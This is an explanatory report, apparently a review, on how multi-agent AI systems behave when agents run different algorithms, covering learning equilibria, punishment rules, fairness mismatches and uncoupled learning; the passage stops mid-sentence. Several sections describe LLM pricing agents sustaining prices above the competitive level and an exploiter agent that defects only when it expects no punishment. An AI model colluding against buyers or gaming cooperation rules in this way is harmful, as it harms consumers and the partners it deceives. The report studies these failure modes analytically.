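# Robustness of AI multi-agent systems to deviation by agents of different internal architecture

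## Agents, algorithms and what an analysis of one strategy checks

A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another's outcomes, such as pricing programs in one market or driverless cars at one junction. Theorists often study these systems by giving every agent the same algorithm and working out what the group does, which this report calls single-strategy analysis. Robustness to deviation by agents of different internal architecture is the extent to which the conclusions of that analysis still hold when one or more agents run a different algorithm.

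Suppose that four firms own the turbines on one wind farm, and that each firm buys its control software from a different developer. A turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, so the power each one produces depends on how much energy the others extract. There is a theorem that if every turbine follows a certain learning rule, which needs only the turbine's own past settings and output, then in the long run the farm spends nearly all its time at the settings with the largest total output. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use a wind farm to motivate results of this kind, and they note that nearly all of them require every player to follow exactly the same algorithm. The four-firm farm does not meet this requirement, and the proof does not show how much of the conclusion still holds without it.

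Mixed groups of agents already exist. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, mention cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which have to coordinate on the same roads, and coding tools such as Cursor, in which agents running on different companies' large language models (LLMs, the text-producing systems behind chatbots) work on the same code. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) observe in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that earlier work on LLM pricing agents mostly tests identical deployments against each other, while a real market is likely to include LLM agents, older learning algorithms and fixed pricing rules.

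### Games, equilibria and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player does in every situation the game can produce. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff, given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

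The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two players choose A or B at the same time, with these payoffs, taken from Shah and Marden (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A is the cooperative action. A player who chooses B earns 0.8 rather than 0.5 if the other player chooses A, and 0.2 rather than 0 if the other chooses B. B is therefore always the best response, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose B, although both would earn more if both chose A. Welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, is 1.0 when both choose A, 0.8 when only one does and 0.4 when neither does.

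In a repeated game, the same players meet over many rounds, and a strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the moves so far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game for a hundred rounds in 1950, and the pair did not play B in every round. John Nash, commenting on the draft report of the experiment, described a rule that game theorists now call GRIM, which is to play A until the other player plays B, then play B forever.

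Two GRIM players cooperate in every round, and each gets 0.5 per round. A player who deviates gets 0.8 once and at most 0.2 in each later round. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. Deviating brings no gain, and a pair of GRIM rules is therefore a Nash equilibrium, when the discount factor is at least (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. A pair of rules that always play B is also a Nash equilibrium. Which outcome a given pair of learning programs will reach depends on their design. As Bichler and colleagues stress, the theory of repeated games establishes which outcomes strategies can sustain, but not which of them the programs will reach.

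### Architecture, self-play and cross-play

An agent's architecture is whatever turns its observations into choices: its learning rule, parameters, underlying model, memory and prompt. Two agents can run the same code and differ only in a parameter, such as the learning rate. They can also have different learning rules. In the experiments of Bichler and colleagues, one pricing algorithm shifts towards prices that have earned high profits, while another estimates the rival's price and picks the best response to it. Agents can run on language models from different developers, or have different information, as when one observes the rival's prices and the other only its own profits. They can also differ in planning horizon. Some algorithms track only past payoffs, while others estimate how today's action will affect later rewards.

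Other parts of an agent may matter more than its underlying model, although the model gets most of the attention. Bichler and colleagues compared two kinds of LLM agent. One set a price every period from a raw market history that included rivals' prices, and the other occasionally issued a probability distribution over prices, based on a summary of its own profits. When each kind played against copies of itself, agents with the raw history could hold prices above the competitive level, while prices set by agents with the summary drifted down towards it. An inspector could not have detected this difference from the model's name alone.

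Self-play is play between copies of one agent, and cross-play is play between agents that people built or trained separately. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that "self-play" sometimes refers to copies of one finished behaviour and sometimes to agents that share a learning algorithm but may each learn something different. Training agents with a shared algorithm is the most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Training a group of agents with different algorithms is rarer.

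In a two-player game where both players receive the same reward, let J(x, y) be the expected reward when agent x takes the first role and agent y the second. The self-play score of x is J(x, x). The cross-play score of x and y is the average over both role assignments, ½ [J(x, y) + J(y, x)]. A large gap between average self-play and average cross-play scores is a sign that agents rely on conventions they formed with their own kind.

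Hayler and colleagues tested LLM agents on a small game that shows such a convention at work. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or quit for 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines for 0.5. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both work perfectly if the two players use the same one. Since strangers have no means of agreeing on either, the sound choice is to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat" and did well with copies of itself. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model treated its own reading as the natural one. Results for later models were mixed. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok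 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents trained with the same algorithm can fail to cooperate even when they differ only in random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. There is also good evidence that small differences in design can be harmless. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of Other-Play, a training method meant to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. The versions differed in neural network type, learning-rate schedule, discount factor and other code details. Eleven played well enough with themselves to be worth comparing. Agents from these versions scored an average of 4.89 with separately trained partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners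 from another version, a difference well inside the margin of error. This result covers only one game and one method, and the method is designed to make separately trained agents compatible, so firms that have not coordinated with each other cannot rely on it.

A further difficulty with larger groups is that how each type of agent behaves among its own kind may not predict how a mixture will behave. In the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), nearly every market populated by a single language model produced price bubbles either in every run or in none. When six different models shared one market, bubbles formed in some runs but not in others, even though only the random seed changed.

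### Deviation in action and deviation in algorithm

A deviating agent runs a different algorithm from the one the other agents share, whether by fault, by design or for gain. This deviation in algorithm replaces the rule that produces all the agent's moves, so it is more drastic than a deviation in action, where an agent makes a single unexpected move and returns to its usual algorithm in the next round.

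The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the two can differ. In this example, both players follow a more forgiving rule than GRIM. They play A, but if anyone plays B in a normal round, both play B for the next two rounds and then return to A. If player 1 is forced to play B once, it collects 0.8 in that round and 0.2 in each of the next two, for a total of 1.2, compared with 1.5 from cooperating. Both players are back at A in the fourth round, and player 1 is worse off for the slip (unless it is impatient, with a discount factor below about 0.62), so the rule is robust to this deviation by any reasonable standard.

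If player 1's rule is instead replaced with "always play B", player 2 still returns to A every third round and meets B each time. Player 1 now averages 0.4 a round and player 2 about 0.13, so welfare drops from 1.0 to about 0.53 and stays there. The earlier recovery depended on player 1 returning to the shared rule, which it no longer does. Player 1 also loses from the change, so an owner who calculated the payoffs would not make it, but a broken controller could still cause it.

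A theorem in game theory links single moves to whole strategies. Roughly, in a repeated game with discounting, where players observe each other's actions, if no single departure from a rule benefits the player who makes it, after any possible history, then replacing the whole rule doesn't benefit that player either. The forgiving rule meets this condition for patient players, which is why "always B" earns less than cooperation. But the condition must hold after every history, including those the group never reaches in normal play, so an experimenter who forces one move in one ordinary round checks very little of it. The condition also concerns only the deviating player's gain, so it doesn't take into account player 2's fall from 0.5 to 0.13.

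Learning algorithms rarely satisfy the condition, because an agent that is still learning does not play a best response after every history. In Shah and Marden's case, the shared learning rule has slips built in, so even an agent with settled behaviour occasionally tries another action. When these experiments are rare enough, two agents with this rule still spend nearly all their time at A, A. But at some settings this tolerance of random slips does not protect player 1's partner, because player 1 can change one parameter of its own copy and move the long-run outcome to B for itself and A for its partner, with payoffs of 0.8 and 0, respectively.

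The forced price cut, an experiment in which a researcher overrides a pricing agent for one period and watches the reaction, tests only deviation in action. Testing deviation in algorithm requires treating the algorithms themselves as the strategies and looking for a learning equilibrium, in which no agent gains by switching to another algorithm.

### Whose cooperation is at stake

An agent built differently from the others can affect a group in three ways. It can disturb the others' learning, as a turbine with a stuck controller does when it changes the results its neighbours learn from. It can exploit the others, taking 0.8 a round while they continue to cooperate. Or it and the others can misread each other, as the two language models did over the light.

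Whether a group ought to withstand any of this depends on how its cooperation affects people outside the game. On the wind farm, A might mean easing off so that the turbines behind get more wind, and everyone who uses the electricity benefits from a rule that keeps the turbines at A. If the players are instead two sellers, A could mean charging a high price and B undercutting the rival. With the same payoffs, welfare still peaks at 1.0 when both choose A, but it includes only the sellers' payoffs and leaves out the buyers who pay the high price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts collusion, which is cooperation where society wants competition, as a separate failure from miscoordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with different goals.

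An undercutting agent in such a market harms its rival but may help buyers, so a pricing rule that could withstand undercutting would be more dangerous. Buyers are not guaranteed to benefit, though. In some of the mixed markets that Bichler and colleagues simulated, both sellers' prices stayed above marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) despite regular undercutting.

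## When the learning algorithm itself is the strategy

Each designer makes its most important choice before the first round, when it picks a learning algorithm for its agent. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) treat this choice as a move in a game between the designers. They see no reason to expect different designers to pick the same algorithm, except in systems built to cooperate, so they look for combinations of algorithms that no designer would want to deviate from.

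In their setting, two agents play a repeated game without knowing its payoffs at the start. They know only that the payoff table belongs to some class, such as all tables with k actions per player. A learning algorithm is a rule that turns everything an agent has observed so far into a probability for each action. Let U₁(M, π, ρ) be player 1's long-run average payoff when the payoff table is M, player 1 runs algorithm π and player 2 runs ρ, and let U₂ be the same for player 2. The pair (π, ρ) is a learning equilibrium if, for every table M in the class and all alternative algorithms π′ and ρ′,

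U₁(M, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(M, π, ρ) and U₂(M, π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(M, π, ρ).

The condition applies to each table separately, so even a designer who knew the payoffs in advance would gain nothing by deploying a different algorithm.

### Convergence in self-play is not enough

Many theorems about learning in games show that if every player uses a certain learning rule, play converges to a Nash equilibrium of the underlying one-round game. But a Nash equilibrium rules out gains from deviating only while the other players' actions stay fixed. An opponent that is still learning keeps changing its actions, and an agent that deviates from the rule may be able to steer those changes.

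*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz) gives an example with two bidders in a repeated auction. In each round, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The item is worth 7 to bidder 1 and 5 to bidder 2. The paper's algorithm, MaxBid, outbids the highest rival bid in its memory, up to one below the item's value to the bidder, and lowers its bid when its memory contains only clear wins. If both bidders run MaxBid, the bids climb towards the auction's equilibrium, where bidder 1 wins at a price of about 5 and bidder 2 earns little or nothing.

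Now suppose that MaxBid remembers only the last round, and that bidder 2 stops using it and instead repeats the bids 1, 1, 3. Bidder 1 wins with a bid of 4, then with 3, and drops to 2 just as bidder 2 bids 3 and wins. Bidder 1 then returns to 4 and the cycle repeats. Bidder 2 makes a profit of 2 every third round, or 2/3 a round on average. Bidder 1's wins at 4 and 3 raise its average profit from about 2 to about 2.33 a round. Both gains come at the seller's expense, because the average price falls from about 5 to 3.33.

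### What the agents must be able to observe

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that learning equilibria exist whenever monitoring is perfect, which in their usage means that each agent sees both players' actions and both payoffs after every round. They prove it by constructing one:

1. The players spend k² rounds going through every combination of actions in a fixed order, after which both know the payoff table.
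2. Both compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, with a shared rule for choosing if there are several, and play it from then on.
3. If one player departs from this plan at any point, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and tries to make the deviator's as low as possible.

The third step is difficult because a player may deviate before the other knows the payoff table. The punisher therefore assumes that every combination of actions it has not yet seen would give the deviator nothing, and chooses the best punishment on that basis. If an unseen combination does give the deviator something, the punisher records the true payoff. There are only k² combinations, so the deviator soon runs out of unseen ones to profit from and ends up with roughly its security level, the most it can guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with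 the number of actions and the precision required, which is why the equilibrium is called efficient.

A learning equilibrium need not be cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this construction leads both agents to play B and earn 0.2 each per round, because both playing B is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. In a second version, the agents aim for the highest total payoff, and if this leaves one player badly off, the other compensates it with a side payment. This version produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no side payments are needed because the game is symmetric.

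If each agent sees the other's actions but not its payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. The proof uses two games that look identical to player 1:

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The only Nash equilibrium is bottom-right in game 1 and top-left in game 2, and an efficient learning equilibrium would have to reach the right one in each. But player 2 can behave in game 2 exactly as it would in game 1. Player 1 cannot tell the difference and moves to the bottom row, so player 2 earns 10 instead of 9 while player 1 drops from 6 to 1. (Agents that observe nothing of each other face a different impossibility result, which the next section covers.)

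Weaker monitoring is enough for some narrower classes of games. When both players always receive the same payoff, they can play at random long enough to try every combination of actions, and then each can repeat the action it played when the highest payoff first occurred. Neither needs to see what the other does, and neither can gain by deviating, because both already get the maximum.

Repeated auctions are another such class. Ashlagi and colleagues let bidders see only the winning bid and how many bidders made it, and they prove that MaxBid is a learning equilibrium if its memory grows without limit. Each win by a deviator raises the highest bid the others remember, which limits how often it can win at a low price within any one span of memory.

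They then ask what happens if the agents do not follow their algorithms at first. Suppose an item is worth 7 to bidder 1 and 3 to bidder 2, and a glitch makes bidder 2 open with a bid of 5. Bidder 1 remembers every round, so it offers 6 in every later round to beat that bid, earning 1 each time. But bidder 2 has gone back to bidding 2, so bidder 1 could double its earnings by bidding 5. The algorithms are therefore no longer in equilibrium after the glitch.

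A robust learning equilibrium is a combination of algorithms that is still a learning equilibrium after any finite number of rounds in which the agents do something else. MaxBid has this property if its memory keeps lengthening but every old round eventually drops out of it. The property also holds if the auction system reports wrong results for a finite period. The theorem applies to repeated first-price auctions with fixed, whole-number valuations. It covers only faults that end, so it does not apply to a bidder whose software stays broken.

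### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020) designed a cooperative learning equilibrium in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* that also works in stochastic games, where actions change the situation the players face next. They restrict it to repeated symmetric games, in which players who swap places also swap payoffs.

With N players, each agent running Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL) learns 2N + 1 value functions, which estimate future reward for each situation and combination of actions. One estimates the largest total reward the group can earn. Two more for each player j estimate the lowest payoff the others can together hold j to (V_r, for retaliation) and the most j can earn by defecting while the others cooperate (V_d, for defection). V_c is j's payoff when everyone cooperates.

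Copies of FCL cooperate by playing the combination of actions with the largest total payoff and rotating the roles, so that each gets the same average. In one of the test games, a Prisoner's Dilemma with altered payoffs, mutual cooperation pays −1 each, but if only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 10. Two FCL agents take turns defecting, and both average 3.5.

If player j defects, the others retaliate for K rounds of the game, where

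K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up.

The formula comes from comparing average payoffs. One defection followed by K rounds of punishment yields an average of (V_d + K·V_r) / (K + 1) per round, and K is the smallest number for which this average does not exceed V_c.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, V_c is 0.5, V_d is 0.8 and V_r is 0.2, so K is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. A player who defects, takes one round of punishment and defects again averages (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, the same as it would get by cooperating. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one round to the minimum made FCL significantly more robust against selfish learners. In this game, a second round of punishment reduces the defector's average to 0.4.

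An agent that switches to B permanently does even worse. As written, FCL recomputes the punishment whenever the other player fails to cooperate, so the punishment never ends for an agent that keeps playing B. The agent earns 0.8 once and 0.2 in every later round, which averages 0.26 over ten rounds and 0.206 over a hundred. No designer who wants a high payoff would choose this over 0.5. But the partner also ends up near 0.2, and welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.4 a round. Like the forgiving rule in the previous section, FCL deters deviation for gain but does not protect the partner from a faulty or malicious agent.

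Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. If a deviating agent's play leads the group through every situation and action repeatedly, the FCL agents' estimates become accurate and their retaliation makes defection unprofitable, as long as they explore rarely enough. If the deviating agent avoids part of the game, the remaining part is still symmetric, and the others can cooperate and retaliate there. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that every agent sees all actions and rewards, that only one agent deviates, and that the FCL agents share the times at which they explore, so that none of them mistakes an experiment for a defection. Agents built by developers who have never been in contact would not share these exploration times.

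In the experiments, two standard selfish learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradient, each played against FCL in small matrix games and four grid games. Neither scored higher on average against FCL than another copy of FCL did, and both scored lower in every two-player game except rock-paper-scissors, where all players averaged zero. In a three-player cake-division game where a lone robber could get half the cake instead of a third, a Q-learning agent facing two FCL agents learned to share. These results fit the theorem but add little to it, since they cover only two simple algorithms out of all the possible deviating algorithms the theorem covers.

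A tougher test is an opponent built to exploit the punishment rule. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché ran one against their own algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, which has no shared timetable and must use a statistical test to infer from the other agent's actions whether it is learning to cooperate. The exploiter simulates this test and defects only when it expects to go unpunished. Clifton and Riché let one designer choose the test's sensitivity and the other choose between learning tit-for-tat and the exploiter. Over 4,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, the equilibrium between the designers' choices gave the first designer −1.23 a round and the second −1.08. The exploitation was modest, and it was temporary, since both sides were cooperating by the end of the runs.

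### When two fair rules collide

The main difficulty with learning equilibrium is that most games have many such equilibria. The definition guarantees that no agent gains by leaving a given combination of algorithms, but it doesn't specify which combination two designers should choose. If they choose algorithms from different equilibria, the guarantee does not apply to the resulting pair.

The difference between them can be trivial. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, FCL agents need to agree on who gets the payoff of 10 first, which depends on how the algorithm numbers the players. Suppose two firms deploy FCL and each numbers its own agent as player 1. Both agents then defect in the same round, and each sees the other defect when it should have cooperated. FCL's rules then require both to retaliate, although they run the same algorithm and would divide the gains in the same way.

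*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a deeper mismatch, in which designers have different but reasonable ideas of what is fair. Its simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players choose between concerts and get nothing if they choose different ones. Bach pays 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while Stravinsky pays 2 to each. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and tossing a shared coin gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. Each of these criteria is a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for the players together, and none depends on which player is which. If player 1's designer maximises the total and player 2's designer maximises the lower payoff, the agents go to different concerts every time and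 both get nothing.

In this game, the agents merely fail to meet, but in a grid game they can also punish each other. Some coins on the grid can be collected only if both players step on them together, while others can be taken by one player alone. Always taking the joint coins gives the largest total, but one player benefits more from them. A designer who dislikes inequality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a solo coin. Stastny and colleagues trained agents with a form of tit-for-tat that learns to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes departures from it. These agents classified some moves as defection even though the other agent was pursuing an impartial welfare function.

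The table gives the scores of independently trained agents in this grid game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions. "Either" means agents that accept both functions.

| | Other player: total | Other player: equality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player: total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| One player: equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
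| One player: either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The mismatch did severe damage when the advantaged player cared about the total and the other cared about equality (0.12), but was harmless when these views were swapped (0.92). This is probably because conflict arises only when each player holds the view that favours itself. With the views swapped, neither asks for more than its partner is willing to give. Unfortunately, designers who choose in their own interest would tend to produce the harmful combination.

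In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin game, independently trained agents typically cooperated. These games have one obvious cooperative outcome, so good results in them are weak evidence about games where the players must also divide a gain. Stastny and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two agents can each follow a strategy that is optimal for its own welfare function and still punish each other forever. In this worst case, neither agent gets a higher payoff than it would if the other were trying only to minimize that payoff.

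### Agreeing on a welfare function beforehand

One proposed remedy is for the designers to agree on a welfare function before deployment. They need not know the environment, because each agent can learn there what maximises the agreed function. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché) presents an algorithm that does this in blocks of time. In each block, an agent learns and then plays the policy that maximises the welfare function, unless the other agent defected in the previous block, in which case it spends the block punishing that agent. The paper proves that two agents using this algorithm form a learning equilibrium and converge to a policy that is at least locally optimal for the agreed function. The proof requires that no early mistake permanently affects the environment, and that each agent can verify whether the other is following the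 algorithm (a later section covers equilibria between programs that read each other's code).

Clifton and Riché acknowledge that agreeing on the welfare function may not be enough, because several outcomes can be equally good. In their coin game, there are often two equally short paths to a coin, and an agent that expects its partner to take one path may treat taking the other as a defection. Clifton and Riché prevented this by training the agents to keep their choices fairly random, which works if both designers do it. So the designers would need to agree on how to break ties and what counts as a defection, as well as on what is fair.

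Designers who never talk might still reach the same solution in a symmetric game. If the players can observe a common coin, every impartial welfare function recommends the same fair toss between the best outcomes. In asymmetric games like the concert example, the designers have no such common answer, and each can only guess which principle the other has chosen.

A designer can hedge by building an agent that accepts several welfare functions. The version Stastny and colleagues tested first checks whether the other agent's behaviour fits a different function on its list. If it does, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no function on the list. In the combination that scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no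 function in common.

This flexibility can be exploited, because an agent that accepts both functions ends up following whichever one is accepted by a partner that accepts only one. Each designer therefore has a reason to list only the function they prefer and let the other's agent adapt. If both designers do this, their agents conflict again.

Two agents from different learning equilibria are also limited in how well they can do together. In the concert game, suppose one equilibrium always leads to Bach and another always leads to Stravinsky. If player 1 comes from the Bach equilibrium and player 2 from the Stravinsky one, player 1 cannot average more than 2. Otherwise, a player 1 in the Stravinsky equilibrium would gain by switching to this algorithm, which an equilibrium rules out. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot average more than 1. Together they get at most 3 a round, compared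 with 5 at Bach or 4 at Stravinsky. An agent that does better than this against partners with other norms cannot be part of a learning equilibrium.

All these proposals also assume that the agents know each other's payoffs. A designer who could misreport its agent's payoffs might agree to any welfare function and then use false payoffs to shift the outcome in its favour, much as player 2 did by pretending to be in game 1.

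Agreement is not always desirable either. Two sellers who agreed that their pricing agents should maximise their combined profits would have formed a cartel. Their customers would be better off if the agents could not agree on how to divide the profits and punished each other with low prices.

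## How one deviating agent upsets a shared learning algorithm

The punishments in the previous section work only if agents can see what the others do. A wind turbine may have nothing to go on except its own settings and its own output. Game theorists call a learning algorithm completely uncoupled if it uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs. (A merely uncoupled algorithm may also use the others' actions, but not their payoffs.)

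*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents the completely uncoupled algorithm behind the first section's wind-farm theorem. Marden, Young and Pao designed it because engineers have no precise model of how the turbines interact. Shah and Marden used this algorithm as a test case to study what happens when every agent but one follows it.

### Content and discontent agents

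Each agent stores a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A small number ε controls how often unlikely events happen, and there are two constants: b, which is at most 1, and c, which is at least the number of agents. Each round then has three steps:

1. A content agent repeats its baseline action, except that with probability ε^c it experiments with a different one. A discontent agent picks any action at random.
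2. Each agent receives a payoff u. If a content agent repeated its baseline action and got its baseline payoff again, nothing changes.
3. In all other cases, the new action and payoff become the agent's baseline. With probability ε^(b(1 − u)) the agent accepts them and is content. Otherwise it is discontent.

With ε = 0.01, b = 1 and c = 2, a content agent experiments about once in 10,000 rounds. It accepts a new payoff of 0.8 with probability 0.40, a payoff of 0.5 with probability 0.10, and a payoff of 0 with probability 0.01. The third step also applies when a content agent repeats its action but its payoff changes because another agent changed its action. The content agent then usually becomes discontent and starts acting at random, which changes other agents' payoffs in turn. Discontent can spread this way through the whole group without the agents exchanging any messages.

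### Why the group settles on the largest total

Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section are discontent, with b = 1, and they happen to play A, A. Each accepts its payoff of 0.5 with probability ε^0.5, so both accept with probability ε. If they play A, B instead, both accept with probability ε^1 × ε^0.2 = ε^1.2, and at B, B the probability is ε^1.6. The exponent is always the number of agents minus the total payoff, so the outcome with the largest total payoff is the easiest to settle on. Leaving a settled outcome takes one experiment, which is equally unlikely at every outcome, so the group spends most of its time at the outcome with the largest total payoff.

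This preference gets stronger as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01, two discontent agents that try A, A are about 2.5 times as likely to settle there as two that try A, B. With ε = 0.000001, they are about 16 times as likely.

An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends there does not shrink to zero as ε goes to zero. When ε is tiny, the group is nearly always at a stochastically stable outcome. To find these outcomes, theorists use the exponent of ε in each unlikely event's probability, which they call the event's resistance. For each resting point, they find the set of moves with the lowest total resistance that would bring the group there from all the other resting points. The resting point with the lowest total is stochastically stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with c = 2, reaching A, A means leaving three other settled outcomes, with a resistance of 2 each, and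 then entering A, A, with a resistance of 1, for a total of 7. The total is 7.2 for A, B and for B, A, 7.6 for B, B, and 8 for the state in which both agents are discontent.

Marden and colleagues prove that if every agent runs the algorithm, the stochastically stable outcomes are exactly those that maximise welfare, as long as the game is interdependent. This means that however one divides the agents into two groups, and whatever they are all currently playing, each group can change the payoff of at least one agent in the other. Their counterexample shows what goes wrong otherwise:

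| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Player 2's actions don't affect player 1, so player 1 doesn't respond when player 2 is discontent. Player 1 settles on A, which is better for itself, and the pair ends up at (A, A) with a total of 0.75, when (B, B) would give 1.0.

The theorem holds whether or not the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither agent switches permanently to B, but only because both follow an algorithm that does not simply pursue the agent's own payoff.

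### An agent that acts at random

Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019), in *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*, studied two simple kinds of deviating agent. A confused agent picks its actions at random, and a stubborn agent never changes its action. They found that under certain conditions a single agent of either kind can significantly alter the long-run behaviour of an entire population. They call an outcome robust if it still describes what the other agents do in the long run.

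Shah and Marden prove that when one agent is confused, all the others are discontent in every stochastically stable state. The confused agent keeps changing another agent's payoff, and that agent becomes discontent and acts at random. Because the agents are interdependent, its random actions change other agents' payoffs in turn, until all of them are discontent. The group then visits every combination of actions equally often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player averages 0.375 a round, and welfare drops from 1.0 to 0.75. The player with the working algorithm would do better to ignore the algorithm and always choose B, which earns 0.5 on average against a random partner.

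Reducing ε makes matters worse here, although it strengthens the guarantee when every agent follows the algorithm. A smaller ε makes an agent less likely to accept a changed payoff, and its payoff keeps changing when its partner is confused.

No completely uncoupled algorithm can keep a group at the best outcome if one member acts at random, since that member will often choose the wrong action. A more reasonable aim is for the remaining agents to do as well as they can on average, but Shah and Marden note that this is also impossible in some interdependent games. However, *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves a welfare guarantee like the original one for interdependent games with independent random disturbances. In that setting every agent still follows the algorithm and reacts to the others' discontent, which an agent acting at random does not do.

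### An agent that never changes its action

A stubborn agent can do harm even if it is stuck on the right action. Suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma always plays A. Player 2 is then effectively alone, choosing between a payoff of 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B, and the algorithm leads it to B. Player 1 gets 0 and welfare falls to 0.8. Player 2 exploits player 1 without intending to. It had played A before only because playing B would have upset player 1, which can't happen when player 1 is stubborn.

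If player 1 is stuck on B instead, player 2 can earn either 0 or 0.2, so it also ends up at B. That protects player 2 from the worst payoff, and an owner who set its agent to always play B would earn 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it earned before. If the players were two sellers, the same fault would help customers, because the algorithm would otherwise lead both sellers to the prices with the highest joint profit, without either seeing the other's price.

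In this example player 2 at least does well for itself. One might therefore ask only that the remaining agents maximise their own total, given whatever the stubborn agent is stuck on. Shah and Marden show with a three-player game that even this can fail. The table gives the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 when player 3 chooses B:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
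| Player 1 chooses B | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

The best outcome, with a total of 1.0, is for player 1 to choose A and the other two to choose B. The algorithm leads to this outcome if all three players run it. If player 3 chooses A, the total is at most 0.2.

If player 3 is stuck on B, which it would be playing anyway, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does. Player 2's action matters to player 1 only when player 3 chooses A, so players 1 and 2 can affect each other only if player 3 is able to switch to A. Without player 2's influence, player 1 settles on B to get 0.1. Player 2's payoff then drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and player 3's from 0.1 to 0. Welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.2, even though the faulty agent is playing the action that the best outcome requires.

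The same game shows that no other completely uncoupled algorithm could solve the problem. If the payoffs in the top right entry of the table are changed to 0, 0 and 0.1, and player 3 is still stuck on B, players 1 and 2 do best when both choose B. To cope with a stubborn agent, an algorithm would have to lead player 1 to A in the original game and to B in the altered one. But player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games and sees nothing else, so under a completely uncoupled algorithm it must behave the same way in both.

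### The same algorithm with a different setting

Random and stubborn agents harm the group without steering it toward any particular outcome. An agent's owner, however, can profit by changing a single number, the constant b. A larger b makes an agent less likely to accept a poor payoff. Shah and Marden prove that if agent j uses the value b_j while all the others use b, the group maximises a sum in which agent j's payoff is multiplied by b_j / b, instead of the plain sum of payoffs.

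In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that player 2 uses b = 0.5 and player 1 uses b = 1, so that player 1's payoff counts double. The weighted sums are:

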